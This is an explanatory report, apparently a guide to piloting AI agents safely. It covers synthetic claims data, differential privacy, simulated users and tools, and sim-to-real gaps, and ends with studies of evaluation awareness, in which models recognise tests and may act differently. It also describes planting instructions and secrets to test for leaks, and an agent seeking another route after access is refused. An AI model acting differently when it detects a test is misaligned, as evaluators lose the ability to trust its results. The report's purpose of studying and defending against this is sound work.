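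Synthetic records built from a programmer's rules contain only the complications that somebody thought of. Liu and David note that simulated data are typically clean and often lack the noise, variability and rare events of real data, and that artificial noise seldom captures the full complexity of live operation. A programmer might deliberately misspell one name in fifty but would probably not think of a claimant who photographs a payslip through a plastic folder, so that glare hides the total.

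Another way is to fit a statistical model to real claims and draw new ones from it. *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025) describes several such models. A copula represents the distribution of each variable separately from the dependencies between variables, such as the tendency of older claimants to have more savings. A generative adversarial network trains one neural network to generate records and another to distinguish them from real ones. Fitted models are useful for testing how an agent handles an ordinary caseload, because they preserve common patterns that a programmer might overlook.

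Synthetic records are much less useful for rare cases. Leaving out the four strangest of 20,000 claims has almost no effect on how well a model describes them on average. A generative adversarial network can also undergo mode collapse and produce only a few kinds of record. Contradictions, such as a payslip that disagrees with the application form, also tend to disappear because they are exceptions to the pattern the model has learned. And if the model generates one claim at a time, it is unlikely to produce a second application from Rosa unless its designer has included links between claims.

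The third method is to ask a language model to write claims. Unlike models fitted to tables, it can write convincing letters and follow a description of an unusual case. But a general request is likely to produce generic claims, and the output may contain invented facts or inherited biases. A department can describe the difficult cases it knows about, but it then depends on its own imagination, as it does when writing rules.

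Quality checks may remove any remaining untidiness. Salesforce's *eVerse* describes a generator that uses language models to fill a customer database for testing agents. The generator removes records that are too similar and checks that each record is consistent with those it depends on. CuratorKIT can reject abusive text, as well as whole records that contain passwords or similar credentials. These checks are reasonable for producing clean data, but when the data is for a safety test, they could remove Rosa's second application as a near-duplicate, a false payslip as an inconsistency and a threatening letter as abuse.

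Salesforce argues that masked data lack the complexity of production data and may make testers too optimistic. This is plausible, but Salesforce is promoting synthetic data as the alternative. In its own demonstration, an agent answered about 35 per cent of synthetic queries correctly at first and about 70 per cent after the developers studied its failures and changed its instructions and tools. If the second test used the same queries, some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The benefits department would need to set aside some claims, masked or invented, and test the agent on them only after it had finished making adjustments.

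### What differential privacy adds and costs

Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, warn that some tools that mask personal information do not do enough to de-identify it. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about any one person, whatever else an attacker knows. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the program that processes them. *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*:

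Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much including Rosa's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.11. At ε = 1, the maximum factor is about 2.72, so the protection is weaker. The program usually enforces this limit by adding random noise, and the guarantee also covers any synthetic records the department generates from the noisy results.

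The loss of accuracy mainly affects rare cases. Suppose the department counts its claims of each kind and gives the noisy counts to a generator. If each person has only one claim, the standard method with an ε of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count. That hardly matters for 4,000 renewals, but it is larger than the entire count for a kind of claim that occurs four times. The generator may produce none of these claims, or five times too many. If people can have two claims, as Rosa does, the department needs twice as much noise to protect them. It could raise ε to keep more detail, but this would weaken the privacy protection.

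A detail that occurs in only one claim cannot reliably appear in the output, because its presence would reveal that the claim was in the data. Better software cannot prevent this loss, and a safety test may depend on the details that are lost.

*De-Identification of French Unstructured Clinical Notes for Machine Learning Tasks* (2022) applies differential privacy to dates. Ordinary date shifting preserves the intervals between events, so someone who knows a few of them may recognise the patient. The French method treats a patient's dates as a series of intervals and divides the privacy budget, ε, among them. If five intervals share the budget equally, each gets a fifth of it and, with the standard kind of noise, needs five times as much noise as it would with the whole budget. Rosa's age is also an interval, from her birth to her application. A few weeks of noise could make her 65 again,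 and this time resetting the clock would not correct her age.

### Measuring similarity with SynAE

When the real data are available, testers can measure how much the synthetic version has lost. Wang and colleagues built SynAE to compare synthetic records of agents at work with real ones. Each record contains a user's instructions, the agent's tool calls and its final output. SynAE measures validity, fidelity and diversity.

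Validity is the share of synthetic records in which the tool calls or output do what the instructions ask. By default, a language model judges this, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators on 100 samples. The model is told that the tool calls must accomplish the goal of the conversation, so it might mark a record as invalid when the agent rightly refuses a stranger's request for Rosa's file. SynAE also accepts users' own checks, which would be safer for tests of refusals.

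Fidelity is similarity to the real data, and SynAE measures it in several ways. One is the distance between patterns of tool use. If *ω*(*f*) is the share of tool calls that go to tool *f* in the real data, and *ω′*(*f*) the share in the synthetic data, then:

tool-usage distance = ½ Σ |*ω*(*f*) − *ω′*(*f*)|

Suppose 50 per cent of the benefits agent's real tool calls look up records, 30 per cent send letters and 20 per cent order payments. If the synthetic shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the real and synthetic calls have no tools in common. Related measures compare how many tools the agent uses and in what order.

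Another fidelity measure, task-difficulty difference, shows whether agents find the synthetic tasks as hard as the real ones. If *h* agents attempt both sets, and agent *j* succeeds on a share *sⱼ* of the real tasks and *s′ⱼ* of the synthetic ones, then:

task-difficulty difference = (1/*h*) Σ |*sⱼ* − *s′ⱼ*|

Wang and colleagues tried this with three agents and conversations generated by a commercial tool. The agents succeeded on 100, 64 and 96 per cent of the real tasks. On one synthetic set they succeeded on 100, 56 and 64 per cent, an average drop of about 13 percentage points. On another set, which the tool had generated with more randomness, they succeeded on 100, 32 and 30 per cent, an average drop of about 33 points. Invented data can therefore make an agent look much worse than it is, and the size of the error can differ between agents, so a department that chose its agent by such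 a test might choose the wrong one.

SynAE measures the diversity of the synthetic data partly by how much the texts differ from one another, and partly by how evenly the records are spread across categories the user chooses, such as kinds of claim.

Wang and colleagues tested these measures on three existing benchmarks, which stood in for real data: 225 conversations about tourist attractions, 200 sets of requests involving files, calculations and travel, and 260 planning questions. They damaged the data in controlled ways and checked whether the scores changed accordingly. Their finding that no single measure suffices is easiest to see in some extreme cases:

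- They filled a dataset with 200 copies of the same requests. Every copy was close to something in the real data, which gave a perfect score of 1.0 for precision. But the copies covered only one of the 200 real samples, so recall was 0.005.
- They asked a language model for conversations about attractions without showing it any real ones. By the measure based on differences between texts, the results were more than twice as diverse as the real conversations. By the spread over cities and types of attraction, they were much less diverse, with a score of 0.84 against 4.26. The final outputs came close to only 16 per cent of the real ones.
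- They changed the type of attraction in some requests to make the data more varied. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82, because a user who now asked for sport might still get a question about museums.

Simple checks such as vocabulary overlap are even less reliable. Overlap rose steadily as the language model received more real examples, while some of the more detailed measures got worse.

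The fidelity measures require access to the real data, which the tester may be using synthetic data to avoid. Staff with lawful access could run the comparison inside the production environment and pass on only the scores. But before launch, a department has real claims and no records of an agent deciding them. It can therefore compare the claims but not the tool calls, unless it uses its officers' past actions as a substitute. Validity and diversity can be measured without real data, but a dataset can score well on both without resembling the department's caseload.

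High fidelity is also weak evidence that a synthetic dataset covers rare dangers. If the dataset omits a situation that accounts for one tool call in 1,000, the tool-usage distance rises by only 0.001. If the real sample also omits the situation, even a perfect copy will omit it. Any estimate of live risk has to allow separately for cases the data doesn't cover.

### Inventing dangerous conditions

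Dangerous cases can also be far more common in invented data than in live data. If Rosa's combination of double claim, age limit and planted instruction occurs once a year, the department can write a hundred versions of it in an afternoon. The results may show what the agent does when such a case arrives, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because the cases are deliberately unrepresentative.

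This is useful only if the invented danger is realistic. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem using 40 photographs of roads, taken from cars on clear days. Six programs added fog, rain, snow or darkness to the photographs. Two of them applied fixed rules, such as reducing the contrast to imitate fog, and four used generative AI. Three AI models then judged whether each picture looked convincing and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged.

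The judges accepted 95 per cent of the pictures from the best generative program but only 26 per cent from the best rule-based one. Fog was the only condition that the rule-based programs imitated fairly well. Judges nearly always rejected pictures from the best rule-based program because the weather looked false. With two of the better generative programs, most rejections were because the program had changed something else in the scene. This may be the more serious fault in a safety test, because if a program adds fog and accidentally removes a cyclist, a car that drives straight on will appear to pass.

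These figures are more useful for comparing programs than for measuring realism. The judges also rejected some real photographs, accepting 93 per cent of those taken in rain and 92 per cent of those taken in snow, perhaps because the weather was too mild to be obvious. Artificial weather may have scored well partly because it was exaggerated. One judge accepted 99 per cent of real photographs but only 44 per cent of artificial ones, so it may have detected faults that the others missed. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the judgments with human ones. Even a picture that looks real to a person may still affect a driving system differently from a real one. The most direct check would be to run the driving system on real and artificial pictures of the same conditions and compare its mistakes.

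The same caution applies to documents. A language model that writes forged payslips may make the forgeries too obvious, and an agent that catches all of them may still miss a more convincing one. The department could ask its fraud investigators to mix their own examples with the generated ones and see whether colleagues can tell which are which.

### Planted secrets

Leaks of personal data are particularly easy to test for with invented data. The department needs only information that the agent should not disclose and that testers can recognise if it does. It can put a different false secret in each record, such as an invented bank reference in Rosa's file, and then search everything the agent produces. If the reference turns up in a letter to another claimant, the agent has leaked it, and the department knows which file it came from.

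The secret has to be somewhere the agent will read, or the test will prove nothing. The testers then need to give the agent ordinary work and also try to extract the secret. Salesforce's generator creates requests that do this, such as one user asking for the details of another user's order. In the benefits office, testers might have a caller pretend to be Rosa's landlord, or plant an instruction requesting her file. They should search for the secret in emails, web requests, notes that the agent keeps for later claims, and calls to outside tools, because a leak may not appear in the agent's reply to the caller.

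Exact matching would miss a secret that the agent translated, encoded or paraphrased. The department should therefore also plant distinctive facts, for example that Rosa once worked as a lighthouse keeper, and have a person or a language model look for any mention of them. It should also leak one secret on purpose to check that the search finds it. If the department plants a false password before it runs a tool like CuratorKIT, the credential filter may delete the entire record, and the agent would then never see the password.

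Planted secrets must also look real without matching anyone's actual data. A field labelled "test secret" may alert the agent to the test, and a random account number may belong to somebody. Masking spoils a leak test, but unlike most tests that masking spoils, it works almost as well with invented records, because it measures where the agent sends information, whether or not the information is true.

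## Simulated users, tools and surroundings

A pilot's fidelity depends on its simulated users and systems as well as on the claims it uses. If the benefits agent writes to a claimant for a missing payslip, somebody has to answer, and if it orders a payment, some program has to accept or refuse the order. In a non-production environment, a language model often plays the claimant, and stand-in software replaces the mail and payment systems.

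### How an interactive trial runs

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, describe a widely used trial of this kind, in which an agent handles customer service for an invented shop or airline. One of the airline tasks works like this:

1. The simulated user, a language model, receives a written instruction that the agent cannot see. It has to play Mia Li, who wants to change her latest booking and fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. If that is impossible, she wants to cancel and rebook.
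2. The agent receives the airline's rules and a set of tools. Under the rules, nobody can change a basic economy ticket, or cancel one more than 24 hours after booking it.
3. The agent looks up the reservation, finds a basic economy ticket from the day before, and offers to cancel it and book another. Its tools are small programs that read or change a test database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The simulated user cannot see what the tools return.
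4. When the simulated user ends the conversation, a checking program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for, such as the size of a refund. The agent passes only if both are right.

This check is fast and objective, and it accepts any conversation that leads to the right result. But it does not cover how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it returns an item without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's rules forbid. In the benefits office, an agent could open a stranger's file and still pass, because reading a record does not change the database. To find out whether its agent keeps to its permissions, a department has to check the log of tool calls as well as the final state.

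The check also requires every task to have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the users' instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained. This makes the scoring fair but removes the unclear requests that an agent is likely to meet in live use.

A good score does not necessarily mean that the agent followed the rules. Some of τ-bench's tools enforce rules, for example by rejecting a payment method not in the customer's profile, so the agent cannot break them. Other rules match common sense. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the agent's instructions, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent in the shop, but from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent at the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary. Benefit rules are probably more like the airline's.

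### When people replace the simulated user

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks. Each task had three human conversations with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

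To measure how closely each model resembled the participants, they built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four of the scores describe the user's behaviour: style of communication, how much information the user gives and when, how the user handles uncertainty, and how the user reacts when something goes wrong. Each combines several simple counts. If a behaviour has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is:

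100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7.

The fifth score compares results. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. If level *k* contains a share *wₖ* of the tasks, and the agent succeeds on a share *sₖ* of them with the simulated user and *hₖ* with people, then:

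calibration error = Σ *wₖ* |*sₖ* − *hₖ*|

An error of zero earns the full 100 points. The sixth score compares the survey ratings that models and people gave to the same conversations.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at playing customers.

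Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Testing with simulators could therefore understate its failure rate by up to about two-fifths (22.2 instead of 36.4 per cent). With four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic.

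The true gap may be larger. The participants were acting out problems that were not their own, and a language model screened out conversations in which they did not play their part well enough. Customers with real grievances and no instructions to follow may be harder to serve.

The human conversations also raise doubts about the final-state check. Participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Participants could be wrong too, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid. But they disagreed with the check often enough that the benefits department should have an officer read a sample of both passes and failures. It should not ask the simulated claimant for an opinion instead, because GPT-5.1, the model that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely,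 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did and considered it much more human-like.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0 per cent of tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. If the benefits department changed its simulator between tests of two versions of its agent, the second version could score higher only because the simulated claimant was easier to deal with.

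To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 of these tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded in simulation, but it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with the participants. Simulation had therefore understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones.

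Despite their apparent differences, both studies found lower overall success rates with people than with simulated users. In the second study, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with American participants and 50.0 per cent with simulated customers. That gap is smaller than the largest one that Zhou and colleagues found.

The result for hard tasks follows partly from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. An agent that failed all five simulated runs can only do as well or better with people. Some tasks will also fall into this group by chance, because an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. And if the same model plays the customer in every run, it may make the same mistake every time, while people vary. The overstatement on moderate tasks does not follow from the definition in this way, but it is based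 on only three tasks.

The studies also used different agents, so the benefits department could not use either one to correct its own results, for example by subtracting 14 points from a simulated success rate. The error varies with the task, the simulator and possibly the agent.

How well simulated customers predict real results also varies between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and compared both groups with participants in the other three countries. In the table, a higher calibration error means simulated customers were a worse guide to that group's results.

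| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This gap was widest among the oldest participants, although only 22 of them were AAVE speakers. Because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot show that dialect alone was responsible.

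The agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong in 39.0 per cent of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 32.2 per cent with simulated customers. In a benefits office, such a detail might be the amount of a payment or the account it goes to. A pilot with one standard simulated claimant could therefore miss a fault that mainly harms one group.

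Telling the simulator where the customer lives does not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

### What cooperative users conceal

Simulated customers tend to be polite, volunteer information and accept whatever the agent proposes. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a human participant returning an air purifier gave just a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns.

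A pilot cannot show how the agent handles ambiguity if every simulated claimant supplies a full name, date of birth and claim number in the first message. A real claimant might write only "it's Lind, about the money". The agent should then ask which Lind and which payment, because guessing could lead it to open the wrong person's file or change the wrong claim.

Simulated users also rarely show anger. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more likely to accuse the agent or bluntly reject its suggestions, while simulators tended to change course politely. An angry claimant might threaten to complain unless the agent pays today, and an agent that tries hard to please could skip an identity check or promise money the claimant is not entitled to. Anger can also hide important information. If the claimant mentions in the middle of a long complaint that her landlord will evict her tomorrow,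 the agent should pass the case to an officer.

In τ-bench, a written instruction fixes the simulated customer's goal before the conversation starts, so the customer never genuinely changes their mind. The instruction may include alternatives, such as Mia Li's wish to rebook, but the customer knows them from the beginning. A real claimant might withdraw an application, learn that this would stop another payment, and ask to reinstate it. The agent would then have to work out which of its earlier actions to reverse.

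Late corrections are even more dangerous. Suppose a claimant gives an account number, the agent orders the payment, and the claimant then remembers that the account belongs to a former partner. The department needs to know whether the agent cancels the payment, tells an officer or only updates the account number for future payments. A pilot won't test this if the simulated claimant gets every detail right the first time.

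A simulated user that agrees too readily can also invalidate a test of the safeguard that asks users to confirm an action. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent said that a reservation did not match the trip the customer had described. The simulated customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway, while the human participant in the same task kept replying that it was the wrong reservation. If a simulated claimant approves nearly everything, the department can find out whether its agent asks for confirmation, but not whether asking prevents mistakes.

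Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones, where the user was more often at fault. Such judgements are not very consistent between studies. Yao and colleagues blamed the simulated user for no more than 4 per cent of the failures they examined in the airline tasks, while Seshadri and colleagues blamed it for 40 per cent in the shop. For safety, the outcome matters more than who was at fault, because money the agent pays to a stranger is lost even if a claimant's confusing message caused the mistake.

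Both studies show that simulated users leave out difficult behaviour. But they measured whether agents completed tasks, not how often agents did something harmful, so they cannot be used to estimate how many unsafe actions that behaviour would have provoked.

### Simulators built from real conversations

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user more difficult by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its expressions of uncertainty rose to about twice the human rate and it expressed emotion less often than before. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

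*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that different models can act out the same user instruction very differently. When told that the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Removing such instructions from the shop tasks raised the agent's success rate with all six simulators, by up to 16.7 points, which shows that the tasks had been difficult partly because of exaggerated acting.

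They instead copied the habits of real people. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with chatbots, and had GPT-4o write a profile of each user. Each profile consists mainly of commands that describe the user's habits, with examples from the user's own messages to show how far to take each one. For example, a command to leave out full stops is followed by two messages without any. This produced 7,275 profiles, which a simulated user can follow while pursuing any goal.

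To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 of the original conversations and asked a language model whether the simulated and real users matched on five aspects of behaviour. They first removed any examples taken from the conversation under test, so as not to give away the answer. The match rate rose from 24.2 per cent without profiles to 45.3 per cent with them. Both figures are raised by one aspect, technical knowledge, which matched about 93 per cent of the time with or without profiles. The average for the other four rose from about 7 to 33 per cent, a large improvement, but most comparisons still did not match.

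They then gave randomly chosen profiles to τ-bench's simulated customers. Averaged over six simulators, the agent's success rate fell by 3.2 points at the airline and 3.5 points in the shop. The individual results ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, so the averages are not very informative. The conversations in which the profile turned a success into a failure are more useful, and Zhu and colleagues identified three causes:

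- The user left out information. In one task, the original simulated customer named two reservations to cancel and told the agent not to touch other passengers' bookings. A terse profile reduced this to a request to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four.
- The agent misunderstood the user's style. A customer who wanted compensation demanded a refund in capital letters, and the agent treated this as a request to cancel.
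- The simulated user abandoned its role. One customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant profile, it agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

The first two are weaknesses in the agent that would not have shown up with a cooperative user, and the four cancelled reservations are the kind of harm a safety pilot should find. The third is a fault in the simulator, so some of the fall in success reflects inaccurate simulation rather than greater realism. WildChat's users are also mostly young and well educated, and they chose to talk to a chatbot. A benefits department would do better to build profiles from its own masked correspondence, if it lawfully can.

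*SimulatorArena*, a 2025 collection of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, gives more favourable evidence for profiles. Simulated users given profiles of people's backgrounds and message styles agreed closely with human judgements. But a poor explanation of algebra is easier to correct than a cancelled reservation, and neither tutoring nor document writing closely resembles a benefits claim.

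A newer approach is to train a model specifically to behave like a user. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human conversations, including some in which people had recorded their private reasons and reactions. They also trained the models to show 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as refusing to answer a question, contradicting an earlier statement, adding requirements late and stating something false as fact.

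On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent of the time when three leading general-purpose models played the customer. Phan and colleagues report a success rate of 63.6 per cent with human customers, and all the purpose-built simulators they tested came within 10.3 points of that. The gap for the general-purpose models may be overstated, because Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6 per cent with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from those conversations, part of the gap reflects a better agent. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that more capable general-purpose models simulate customers accurately.

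The larger MIMESIS model's score also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The model scored 94.0 on the five aspects of behaviour from RealUserSim, but 80.2 on a version of Zhou and colleagues' index that leaves out the survey ratings. People scored 91.8 on that same version.

A simulated user may score well despite a serious fault. A separate group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately damaged simulated users in ten ways. Some pursued the wrong goal, some stopped too early, and some approved broken work or favoured one agent over others. The researchers then tested four existing methods of evaluating simulators, adapted to conversations in which users and agents build things such as web apps and games. Three methods detected six, five and six of the ten faults. The fourth, which came from the study with 451 participants,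 detected none. No method detected the favouritism, and some combined scores were higher for simulated users instructed to accept broken work.

The group's own method detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the group also chose the faults. The method compares whole populations of users, checks individual conversations against the original user's goal and constraints, and tests whether the simulator ranks agents correctly. None of the six simulators came first on all three checks.

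Simulated users can still help with stress tests. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues generate users from synthetic business records. These users have seven adjustable personality traits and include ten adversarial types. A benefits department could use a similar set of simulated claimants to find out whether any kind of claimant can push its agent into an unsafe action. As with invented dangerous records, the results would not show how often such actions happen in live use.

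To estimate live performance, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. The benefits department could ask claimants' advisers to play the claimants in 60 of its 300 cases, including some who are angry, confused or forgetful. If the agent does markedly worse with the advisers than with the simulated users, the department should not rely on its simulated results for the other 240 cases.

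### Stand-in tools

The agent's tools also need substitutes, and three kinds are common. The simplest returns a fixed response, such as reporting that every payment the agent orders has succeeded. The second is a working copy, which keeps records and changes them when the agent acts, as τ-bench's tools do. *REAL*, for example, provides replicas of 11 well-known websites, on which agents can carry out 112 tasks without affecting the real sites. In the third kind, a language model reads the agent's request and writes a plausible response. Yao and colleagues cite ToolEmu as an example, and OpenAI uses simulated tools when it replays old conversations with a new model.

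All three kinds can leave out faults that occur in live use:

| Live fault | Fixed response | Working copy | Response from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The answer always comes at once. | With little data and few users, the copy may be faster than the live system. | The model can write that a payment is pending, but no payment is in progress to settle what happens next. |
| Partial failure | Every order succeeds completely. | A simple program completes an action or rejects it, with nothing in between. | The model may report that half an action failed and later describe all of it as complete. |
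| Permission error | The answer is the same for every account. | The test account may have wider access than the live one. | The model may invent rules about who has access. |
| Irreversible effect | Nothing changes, so there is nothing to reverse. | Testers can reset the copy after every run. | The model may accept a request to undo something that is permanent in live use. |

These faults are most dangerous in combination. Suppose the agent orders a £400 payment and the payment system makes it, but the confirmation is lost. The agent waits, sees an error and orders the payment again. The claimant receives £800, and the department may not be able to recover the excess.

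Neither a fixed response nor a working copy that confirms every payment immediately would reveal this, because the first order would always appear to succeed. A language model could write a convincing timeout message, but without a ledger behind it, nothing would establish whether the first payment went through. The best test would be a working copy that records the payment but withholds the confirmation. A careful agent would check the ledger before trying again.

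*When Simulation Lies* describes a benchmark that adds such faults systematically. It has 22 types of disturbance, each based on a reported software fault or another documented failure. In live systems, a user's typing error can lead an agent to call a tool that does not exist, a badly chosen time limit can leave it waiting indefinitely, and two tools with the same name on different servers can freeze the software that connects them. Tests that assume reliable tools miss these failures. The benchmark still covers only known faults, so the benefits department would have to add those of its own ageing payment system.

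If the test account can open every record, the pilot cannot show what the agent does when the live system refuses access. The agent might stop, ask an officer, or look for another route to the same information, and the last of these would be a serious safety failure. A test account with narrow access can also mislead, because an agent can look well behaved when it has had no opportunity to misbehave. The department should copy the live permissions exactly, then add cases in which access fails unexpectedly.

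Many test environments give agents little to damage. According to *AppWorld-UL*, current benchmarks of how agents deal with users often rely on small environments with few tools, many of which change nothing. In its own 306 tasks, which use nine simulated apps, the agent sometimes has to ask a question, request confirmation or tell the user that a task is impossible. Such an environment can show whether an agent asks before it acts. The consequences are simulated, but testers can treat them as real. If the benefits agent sends a letter to the wrong address and then corrects the address, the final database may be correct, but the testers should still count a failure because in live operation a stranger would have the letter.

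### Vehicles and robots

A driving simulator has to imitate physics as well as people and software. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap, a term that researchers who study simulated users have borrowed. Engineers can measure much of this gap directly. They drive a car on a test track and record its speed, steering, braking and position. Then they give the simulator the same starting conditions and commands, and compare the results. If they adjust the simulator to fit some of the runs, they need to set others aside for the final comparison.

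How much simulator error is acceptable depends on the safety claim being tested. Suppose a car braking from 50 kilometres per hour on a wet track needs 16 metres to stop, but only 14 in the simulator. If a pedestrian is 15 metres away, that 2-metre error means the simulator shows the car stopping in time when the real car would hit the pedestrian. Close agreement on a wet road is also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice, so engineers can rely on it only in conditions like those they measured.

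Besides matching a real car's braking, the simulator's cameras and other sensors must lead the driving system to make the same mistakes as real ones. For a robot arm, engineers can compare how often it drops the same objects in the simulator and in the workshop, since small errors in simulated friction or weight can determine whether a grip holds. Simulated pedestrians and drivers present much the same problem as simulated claimants. If they always wait for the car to pass, the simulator never tests braking when somebody steps into the road, even if it reproduces the brakes perfectly.

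## Whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test

An agent built on a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". It can make a pilot's results misleading even if the claims, the simulated claimants and the tools all match live operation.

### What gives a trial away

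Prepared claims contain many signs that they are tests. The most obvious are names like "Test Claimant" and "[REDACTED]". The records may be too tidy, with no misspellings or late payslips, and the claimant may have a new account and no earlier letters or old addresses. The request may read like an exam question, with every relevant fact in one paragraph. Testers who want to know whether an agent will misuse something also tend to make misuse easy, for example by leaving an unlocked payroll file beside a claim that has nothing to do with payroll.

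Some models already distinguish test material from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probes separated test prompts from real-world ones and correctly classified current safety tests as tests.

A system may recognise a test by its format rather than its content. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether open models could tell tests from ordinary use. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on one set of conversations, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.508 on another set, where exam-style prompts came from ordinary use as well as from tests, because it called almost anything in an exam format a test. A department that pasted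 real claims into an exam-style template could therefore make them look invented to the system.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition of a test depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic detail may not help much. In the benefits office, a believable reason for the agent to have the payroll file might do more than authentic letterheads to keep it from recognising the test.

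Simulated tools can also arouse suspicion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated cyber-security challenges in which a language model wrote the tools' responses. In 89 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses were fabricated. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 24 per cent, and the other six models in less than 10 per cent.

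### Three measures of recognition

To measure recognition, Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify 500 conversations as tests or ordinary use. Of the 37, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so while it decides a claim.

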